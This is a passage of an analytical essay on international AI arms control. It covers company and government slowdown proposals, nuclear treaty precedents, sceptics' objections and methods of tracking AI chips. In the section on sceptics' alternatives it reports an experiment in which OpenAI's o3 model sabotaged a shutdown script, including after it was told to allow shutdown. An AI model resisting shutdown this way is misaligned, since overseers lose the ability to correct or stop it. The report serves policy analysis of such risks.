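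Under the law described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, submit to independent tests, and give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The government could block unsafe models, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

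Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait for now, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the wait may grow over time. The AI Futures Project suggested about nine months for a similar rule. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January. A company that moves alone loses ground with every day of delay, which may explain why Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one it wants for everybody.

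OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word that actually appears in a text of $N$ words, then

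$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

An arms control agreement needs a unit that both sides can measure, and perplexity is not yet one. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also computes its published figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

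President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses that term for all AI, in September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, a team to test them, an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work as intended, and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories set no common testing method and that the government appoints no common auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as allowing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

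| Measure | Whom it would bind | Main duties | Who would check | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposed law | US frontier developers | Risk assessments, outside tests, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days | Public agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Law, if Congress passes it |
| Anthropic's own measures | Anthropic | Wait of 14 days; next large training run no earlier than January | Embedded evaluators from the non-profit METR | Company policy |
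| OpenAI's shared standards | Companies that agree to them | Adequate safeguards before each capability threshold | Not specified | Agreement among companies |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal controls and an outside audit of them | Each company's auditor | Voluntary |

None of these measures limits training compute or binds a Chinese company, but they could still help with Baker's second preparation, which calls for precedents and legal powers. The accord and the embedded evaluators set a precedent for having outsiders inside AI companies. Of the four, only Anthropic's proposed law would create legal powers. Laws requiring companies to keep records would also give later inspectors something to check.

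AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major companies. But Beijing would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen by an American company. In nearly all the two-party treaties in the Uppsala data, each side sent its own inspectors. Moving from domestic audits to an international agreement would therefore require companies to admit foreign inspectors, or people both governments trust, and no domestic measure tests whether companies would accept that.

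### Whether small steps grow in time

Baker traced the strongest inspection systems back to weaker ones, which leaves out weak systems that never became stronger. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, still has no standing inspection system, and talks on adding one failed. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspections to verify, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a comprehensive ban.

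These cases suggest that small agreements don't grow by themselves. Baker claims only that governments could strengthen his incomplete system "if and when the political will arises". Iraq's programme created that will, and governments could give the new powers to the IAEA because it already existed. On this reading, a small agreement is worth having because governments can expand it after a shock much faster than they could build a new one.

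A smaller agreement is not always easier to check. The AI Futures Project treats a temporary pause as the simplest of its options, because companies could be told to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, and any training would be a violation. If a rule allowed some research, auditors would have to decide which projects improved safety and which improved capabilities, and the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find that very difficult.

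Time is the harder problem. The first treaty that let Americans and Soviets inspect each other's missiles came fifteen years after SALT I. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test ban's verification system. If AI changes every 6 to 24 months, 20 years would cover 10 to 40 cycles of change. The cycles may also be getting shorter, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Supporters of a ban conclude that slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, responded to Amodei's plan by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

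Daley replies that the Group of Scientific Experts shows that shared technical work can come before political agreement. He concedes that the model is imperfect because the group took so long and could rely on existing arms control institutions. An AI version would have to work in short cycles, with government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists testing what a monitoring method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They could begin with unofficial exercises or parallel national ones, without waiting for a treaty.

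Trager cites the Financial Action Task Force as an example of speed because it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. By then the task force was twelve years old and already had members, standards and a working procedure. This is a good reason to found an AI body early, but a new body could not count on moving as fast.

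## The case that the precedents argue against a treaty

Sceptics read the history of nuclear agreements as a warning, while advocates of a halt and advocates of smaller steps both treat those agreements as something to build on. The strategist Colin Gray gave the most sweeping version of the warning in the title of his 1992 book, *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*.

### Gray's paradox

Gray argued that arms control is either impossible or unimportant. In his view, a government wants arms control with a rival it might have to fight, but such a rival has armed for a political purpose and won't give up weapons it thinks that purpose requires. If the hostility fades, the rival may accept limits, but by then its weapons are much less of a danger.

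The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute, revived the argument in August 2026 with *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), which applies it to a century of agreements. Germany began breaking the Treaty of Versailles on the day it signed in 1919. American officials expected the 1972 ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence to slow the Soviet build-up, but Moscow then greatly increased its number of warheads. When the United States left the treaty in 2002, many people expected a new arms race, but the United States and Russia signed a treaty that reduced their long-range forces. Dodge concludes that rivals arm for their own reasons and that American restraint does not lead them to hold back.

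She adds that democracies tend to obey even the "spirit" of a treaty, while authoritarian states ignore whatever becomes inconvenient. Elected leaders who signed an agreement are also reluctant to tell voters that it is failing, so they play down violations. Dodge wants a red team, whose job is to attack the plan, to advise every American negotiation. She also wants Congress to demand a list of likely violations beforehand, with a penalty for each. She thinks that without such changes, the United States would be safer with no arms control at all.

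Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, extend this argument to AI. They say China favours international controls because American companies would obey the rules while Chinese ones cheated, and because China is behind and so gains if everyone else slows down.

Gray's argument is hard to test because it can explain any outcome. If two states reach an agreement, a follower of Gray can say that they were no longer real enemies. A fair test needs independent evidence of hostility, and by that standard several agreements count against him. President Nixon signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, while Soviet troops were still fighting US-armed rebels in Afghanistan.

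Rivals can sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three reasons: to disarm, to remove weapons that reward whoever strikes first, and to gain an advantage. The Nixon administration's ABM Treaty served all three. Dodge is right that Moscow looked for advantage in negotiations, but Washington did too, and they still reached a deal.

Her example of the Soviet warheads is also weaker than it looks. SALT I limited missile launchers, not warheads, so both countries could put several warheads on each missile, and the United States had started first. The episode does show that a limit on one quantity pushes competition into another. A cap on training compute would likewise push developers toward improving algorithms and using more computation at inference.

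Gray's argument is stronger on deep cuts. Perkovich puts the peak American and Soviet stockpiles at about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 long-range warheads each today. Most of that reduction came during or after the end of the Cold War. The record suggests that hostile states can agree to caps but rarely give up much until relations improve. A halt to frontier AI would require more sacrifice than a cap.

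Perkovich partly agrees with Dodge about cheating, accepting that it may be less risky for a state with no opposition parties or free press. But violations are not always permanent. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, and later corrected the violation. Neither Russia nor China has openly exploded a nuclear device since 1996, contrary to Dodge's claim that rivals ignored the American halt to nuclear testing. However, the Arms Control Association reports that American officials accuse China of having resumed tests.

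Dodge and Hochberg's two reasons also fit poorly with Gray's argument. If a slowdown would help China, China has a motive to agree to one, and hostility would not stop it from signing. Their case then depends on whether verification could catch China cheating.

### The agreements that ended

Gray's argument would apply in any decade. A more recent argument is based on the treaties that have ended or lost members since 2002. That year, the United States left the ABM Treaty to build defences against missiles from states such as Iran and North Korea. The INF Treaty ended in 2019. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, in 2020, and Russia left in 2021. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

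Nothing comparable has replaced New START. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two sides worked on a new framework, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the treaty lapsed, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant reported finding no treaty limits, tacit understandings or negotiations between the two countries, for the first time since the 1970s.

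The promise of a dialogue at Shenzhen in November did little to change this. Of the four points in the text that Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces, only the last concerns nuclear weapons. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. China dropped separate talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, in protest at American arms transfers to Taiwan.

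Some less ambitious arrangements have survived. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and run crisis centres around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the American centre used its link to assure Moscow that the heightened American alert was not aimed at Russia. China has no launch-notification agreement with the United States, but it voluntarily gave notice before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Such measures place little burden on states and set no limits, which may be why they last. An AI equivalent would be a hotline or an exchange of warnings about incidents, which is far less than either camp of treaty advocates wants.

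The usual reply is that the lapsed treaties worked for a long time. The ABM Treaty was in force for almost 30 years and the INF Treaty for 31. START I and New START each ran for 15 years, the longest their texts allowed without a new agreement or a further extension. A treaty that restrains two rivals for decades and then ends has not failed in any ordinary sense. Fithian and Holliday's ten-year pause would not last as long as any of these four treaties did.

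That reply leaves out treaties that never took effect. Perkovich points out that several went unratified, and a government deciding whether to begin negotiations has to count those too. Expiry may also do more damage with AI than with nuclear weapons. When New START lapsed, neither side gained a decisive weapon overnight, and each could still retaliate against an attack. If an AI halt collapsed after decades, the former members might hold far more chips than at the start and could begin training immediately.

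Several of the agreements also weakened because circumstances changed. Neither the INF Treaty nor New START bound China, and its growing arsenal made limits on two countries less attractive to Washington. Perkovich adds that compromising with an adversary increasingly hurts American politicians at home. Frontier AI is now mostly American and Chinese, so two governments could settle much of the matter, as two governments could in 1972. But another country might become important in AI while a treaty is in force.

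These precedents don't establish how likely an AI treaty is. Arms control agreements may be rare because the conditions for them are rare, as Coe and Vaynman argue, citing the trade-off between transparency and security. If so, the poor average is a reason for negotiators to find out whether AI meets those conditions.

### Whether nuclear weapons are the right comparison

Other sceptics do not object to arms control but think AI is too different from nuclear weapons for nuclear arms control to serve as a model. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make this case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, pointing to three differences.

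1. **Scope.** Nuclear technology has one use of overwhelming strategic importance, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI has uses throughout the economy and is not itself a weapon.
2. **Control of inputs.** Nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest thing AI has, but smugglers move them, rivals can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. A finished model is software that anyone can copy.
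3. **Strategic value.** A state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. If freely downloadable models are good enough for most business and military purposes, few states need a large stock of the best chips, and a cartel that withheld those chips would have little leverage.

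This is a strong objection to a treaty meant to keep AI from spreading. It is weaker against a halt at the frontier, which needs to stop only very large training runs and can leave existing models in circulation. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would shrink the third difference, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Much of the disagreement is over whether AI will reach such a decisive threshold. People who expect gradual improvement instead have little reason to accept a halt. Those who expect a threshold have reason to want a treaty, but also to fear that governments will race to reach it first.

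Dodge and Hochberg call AI arms control a "category error", in a passage they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote. The same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design on the same day, and an inspector counting the equipment would notice no change. This is a serious problem for limits on use. *AI and Arms Control* says that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that rules on specific uses may still be possible. A limit on training, however, does not require inspectors to sort good uses from bad ones.

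A treaty on advanced AI requires governments to give up the commercial value of the next model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview with the former Treasury official Connor Martin, cites a forecast that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Share prices fell when the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September. Only governments bought Cold War missiles, so limiting those missiles did not take a product away from businesses and consumers.

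Martin considers an indefinite pause impractical because people in the industry believe that someone will eventually build whatever is possible. He also describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down if it could be sure that the others would. Enforceable rules help most in this situation. The ban on chemical weapons already binds private industry through national laws, so private ownership is a smaller obstacle than the money at stake.

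*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) answers this objection by citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which already governs a technology with both peaceful and military uses. But that treaty lets its members have nuclear power stations, whereas a halt would forbid the product that companies want to sell. Sharing the peaceful technology also has risks. Dodge and Hochberg recall that some of the technology and trained people that countries gained from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme ended up in weapons projects. The MIRI draft would attract members partly by offering access to AI infrastructure, so it would have to prevent a similar diversion.

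Most nuclear limits also applied to weapons that already existed. SALT and START limited the number of launchers and bombers while weapons research continued. A halt to frontier AI would stop development before the dangerous system exists. The nearest exception is a clause of the ABM Treaty that barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing or testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. American negotiators took "development" to begin when a prototype left the laboratory for field tests, because the other side could observe field tests. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to build defences in space, adopted a looser reading, and the two governments argued over it for years.

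A large training run resembles a field test in that both need a lot of visible equipment. The small experiments that lead to better algorithms are more like the laboratory work that the ABM Treaty did not restrict. The precedent therefore offers some support for limiting large runs, but none for the research bans in the MIRI draft.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, would draw lessons from earlier information technologies rather than from nuclear weapons. She expects states to adopt artificial general intelligence as they adopted those technologies, without the shock that the atomic bomb caused. One example, the failed American attempt to restrict RSA encryption, is a discouraging precedent for controlling algorithms but is less relevant to controlling chips.

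How much these objections matter depends on what an advocate takes from the nuclear record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed scholarly work that compares AI to nuclear technology and found that several uses of the comparison do not require the two to be similar. For example, an engineer can learn from how inspectors seal a container without believing that a chip is like uranium. But the argument that an AI treaty will succeed because nuclear treaties did depends on that similarity, and the differences Horowitz and Kahn describe are good reasons to reject it.

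### What sceptics would do instead

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep its lead by moving as fast as possible and denying China the inputs to advanced AI. Export controls would cover chips, the machines that make them, cloud access, software and skilled people. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they admit that current enforcement has gaps.

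Their plan requires much of what they say is impossible under a treaty. To deny China chips, American officials would have to track where the chips go without inspectors in China. As Chinese chip factories improved, export controls would lose their effect, but a treaty could still cover those factories. Horowitz and Kahn, who do not favor a nuclear-style treaty, think export controls only postpone the day competitors catch up.

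Racing also leaves the danger from the technology itself in place. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to control the spread of such systems, but it is at least as good a reason for the leading country to be careful with its own.

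A second alternative is to deter states by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then perhaps with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for a monopoly on such AI. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and building up a country's own strength.

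The proposal has drawn many critics. Those cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) include David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, who has identified changes that MAIM would need before it could deter, and two RAND researchers who studied the risks of preventive attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises several problems:

- The threat works only if the important decision-makers on each side already know about it and believe it.
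- An attack on a data centre could escalate, in the worst case to nuclear war.
- Better chips and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary.
- Each state would want AI that favoured it and policed its rivals, which might make the systems themselves more inclined to seek power.

The paper grants that an unrestrained race also risks escalation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, since none would sit by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. On that view, it makes sense to make the threats stable.

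The Cold War suggests that MAIM is less of an alternative to a treaty than it seems. Deterrence and arms control worked together, and the ABM Treaty strengthened deterrence by leaving both the United States and the Soviet Union open to retaliation. MAIM requires reliable knowledge of what a rival is training, which inspections could provide, and agreement about what would provoke an attack, which countries could negotiate. The MIRI draft is also ultimately backed by the threat of force. The main difference is that MAIM's advocates do not make restraint depend on a signed agreement.

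The remaining option is to let AI advance and prepare for its effects. Horowitz and Kahn would adapt existing institutions, such as drug regulators and the bodies that set rules for aviation and telecommunications, so that each handles AI in its own field. Cybersecurity offers an example of preparation. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the programs' makers. The company gave selected defenders access first so that they could repair the flaws. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the danger, but a delay is useful if defenders can fix the flaws before attackers find them. Delay helps much less against a pathogen, for which a vaccine may take months, and it offers no protection if people have lost control of the AI system itself.

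## Whether AI chips can be tracked as nuclear material is

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt that governments can control chips as tightly as they control plutonium and enriched uranium. Every plan for limiting frontier AI requires governments to come fairly close to that level of control, because inspectors can't check how chips are used if they don't know where the chips are. The IAEA has spent decades working out how to account for nuclear material, and its methods are a good standard for judging how well inspectors could track chips.

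### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

A state under full safeguards declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of every plant that holds any. Inspectors check each plant against its design to learn how material could leave. The operator records the material that enters and leaves, and the state reports the figures to the IAEA, which received almost a million such entries in 2014 (IAEA, 2015).

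Next, the inspectors take their own measurements. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, send samples to a laboratory and measure the radiation from closed drums with portable detectors. Between visits they use seals and cameras, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as a complement to the accounts. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. The IAEA sets some cameras to take a picture every second and others every ten minutes or more. A storage hall can have the longer interval if moving material there requires setting up a crane.

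About once a year the operator takes stock, and the inspectors check the material balance:

$$\text{material unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}$$

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors have to decide whether these causes explain the difference. They judge its importance by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched material, such as power-station fuel.

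The method works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has stolen any. At plants of that size, the agency relies more on cameras, seals and permanently installed instruments.

The IAEA's safeguards system is fairly small. During the pandemic it covered 230,754 significant quantities of nuclear material at 1,353 facilities and other locations, using 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras. The agency regularly sends out only about 275 inspectors. Its records remain useful even when a state shuts inspectors out. In Iran, for example, the agency still knows that the highly enriched uranium it can no longer monitor amounts to about ten significant quantities.

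### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a full safeguards agreement. In the 1980s inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Elsewhere in the same complex, and at sites the inspectors had never heard of, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities. The agency could in principle demand a special inspection somewhere else, but had never done so at an undeclared site.

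After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel between two inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and inspectors with a mandate from the UN Security Council uncovered the programme in 1991.

Iraq's accounts were correct, since the declared material was where Iraq said it was, but they were badly incomplete. The main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also describe places that hold no nuclear material, such as factories for centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can then request access to these places, which NTI, a Washington non-profit, calls "complementary access", usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes only two hours'. They can wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium, which remain for years after the equipment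 is gone. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace how the agency also came to assess each state as a whole.

It remains much harder to verify that a country has declared all its nuclear material than to verify that its declarations are correct. Hiroshima for Peace summarises one annual assessment in which the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries. In 60 others, it was still looking for undeclared activities. For the 45 countries with a full safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, it could conclude only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

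The United States and China are in none of these groups. Like the other three recognised nuclear powers, they have voluntary agreements under which the agency checks selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. So the two countries that would have to lead an AI treaty have never accepted for their own uranium the kind of accounting that the treaty would apply to their chips.

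### The chip supply chain

Before working on the MIRI draft, Aaron Scher co-wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which recommends that treaty members find AI hardware by tracking chips from the factory, with searches for secret data centres as a supplement. Few companies make the chips, while hidden sites may be hard to spot. Inspectors would establish where each chip was at one moment and then keep it under watch.

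| Stage | Who controls it | What inspectors could count | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML alone, for the most advanced machines | Machines and their locations | China makes AI chips on older machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC and Samsung; SMIC in China | Silicon wafers in, working chips out | The share of chips that work varies |
| Packaging and memory | A few Asian and American companies | Memory stacks and finished processors | Stockpiled parts |
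| Sale | Nvidia and other designers, server makers, dealers | Serial numbers | Resale |
| Data centre | Mostly a few large cloud companies | Chips in racks | Small or undeclared sites |
| Disposal | The last owner | Destroyed chips | No common register |

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines are the tightest bottleneck in the AI chip supply chain. They are huge, there are few of them, and ASML does not ship them to China. But the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips without them, by exposing the same wafer repeatedly on less advanced equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, does not expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

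Inspectors at a fabrication plant would face a problem similar to the one with plutonium, because some of the chips on each wafer don't work. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that 26% of SMIC's chips work at its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% at TSMC. If the true share at SMIC were 29%, the plant would produce over a tenth more working chips from the same wafers. Inspectors would therefore need to see the test results as well as count the wafers.

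Inspectors could make a second count at the packaging stage, where a factory mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough to keep it running. Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses eight stacks, so inspectors who know how many stacks a packaging plant has received can estimate how many chips it should produce. The check does not work for every chip, because one version of Huawei's newest model probably uses ordinary, slower memory. It also depends on controls earlier in the supply chain, which have failed at least once. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

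A finished chip is easier to account for than plutonium. It has a serial number, it doesn't stick to pipes, and a count of whole objects has no measurement error. Nor would inspectors have to examine every one. If a share $f$ of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check $n$ of them at random, the probability of finding at least one gap is about

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of a site's chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of detecting the loss, whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million. IAEA inspectors use the same reasoning to choose their samples. However, this method covers only declared chips, and inspections in Iraq had the same limit.

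### The stock already sold

Nobody registered most of the existing chips when they left the factory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. By July there were about 20 million AI chips in data centres, according to a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). If all of them sat in modern racks of 72, they would fill about 280,000 racks, ten times the number of seals the IAEA manages. Older servers hold only eight chips, so the number of objects to seal would be higher.

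The backlog of unregistered chips is less daunting because computing power is growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued and a register covered every new chip from today, unregistered chips would fall to about 40% of the world's capacity after one year and 16% after two. If production growth were halted and yearly sales stayed at their latest level, they would still make up about 45% after two years. The number of unregistered chips would fall only as they wore out or as owners declared them.

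The owners of most AI computing capacity would be easy to find. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. But even a careful search by outsiders leaves much of that capacity unlocated. In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world total.

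Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape from a weak system. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly 300,000 of these appear in indictments and press investigations, though many of those cases have not yet been proved in court. The rest of the estimate depends mainly on how much smuggling goes unnoticed, and Epoch AI thinks authorities and journalists might have detected between 10% and 80% of it.

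Two of the clues came from the kind of bookkeeping the IAEA does. Press reports said Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. An inspector would treat that gap as a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show where the processors went. The other clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

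These figures are a poor guide to what would happen under a treaty, because the Chinese government does not support the export controls and reselling restricted chips is legal in China. Under a treaty, Beijing would have promised to police that market, so large open dealers should disappear. A government that wanted to cheat could still protect a few secret buyers, and it would already have hundreds of thousands of chips that no foreign register has covered.

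Location also reveals little about who is using a chip. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million that they rent through clouds abroad. A register could list the correct location of every rented chip without showing who was training a model on them.

### China's own production

A treaty that tracked only American designs would leave out Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because each is much weaker than an Nvidia chip, they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6%.

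The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign parts, along with smuggled ones. Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This scarcity makes memory useful for inspectors to count, but it won't last forever because Chinese memory makers are expanding.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test of what national technical means can establish. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, started from commercial satellite images. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the analysts estimated the power each building could use from the number and size of its rooftop cooling units. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too little cooling. At the others, they looked for vapour above the cooling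 towers and for coloured blurs, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes the picture.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) concluded that three buildings at Horinger were running, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That makes the site one of China's largest AI data centres, though it has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A fourth building will probably start running in December, and the paper projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for the site in early 2028.

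Public satellite images showed the buildings and roughly when they came into use, but not the chips inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the types and numbers of chips from Huawei's estimated sales, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger held only about 11% of all the chips of Huawei's main 2025 model. The rest are elsewhere, and published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ 15-fold (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, but an inspector with access to the buildings would settle the count in days.

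### Physical inspection and location checks

Scher and Thiergart compare two ways to track a declared chip. Inspectors can visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras. This needs no new technology and could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Alternatively, the chip could report its own location, so companies would not have to host inspectors and might reveal only the chip's general area.

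One such method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret digital key, and the server measures the time between the two. A signal travels at most 300 km in a millisecond, so for a round trip of time $t$ the distance $d$ to the chip is limited:

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light allows.

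The method's weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought that chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method. If a chip stops answering, that shows something is wrong, as a broken seal does, but not where the chip is, so somebody still has to visit.

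By late 2026 a simpler version was coming into use. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track where processors are for audits by the US government. In March, Nvidia's trade association had called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

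Those statements concern smugglers. Software that catches a dishonest dealer may not withstand an intelligence service that can study the chip in its own laboratory for years. Physical inspection is the only method ready now for a treaty between the United States and China, and nobody has yet tried it internationally. Inspectors could use location software to decide which sites to visit first.

### American law in December 2026

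The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch. The Commerce Department could accept other safeguards, including on-site audits, and would have a year to impose the requirement.

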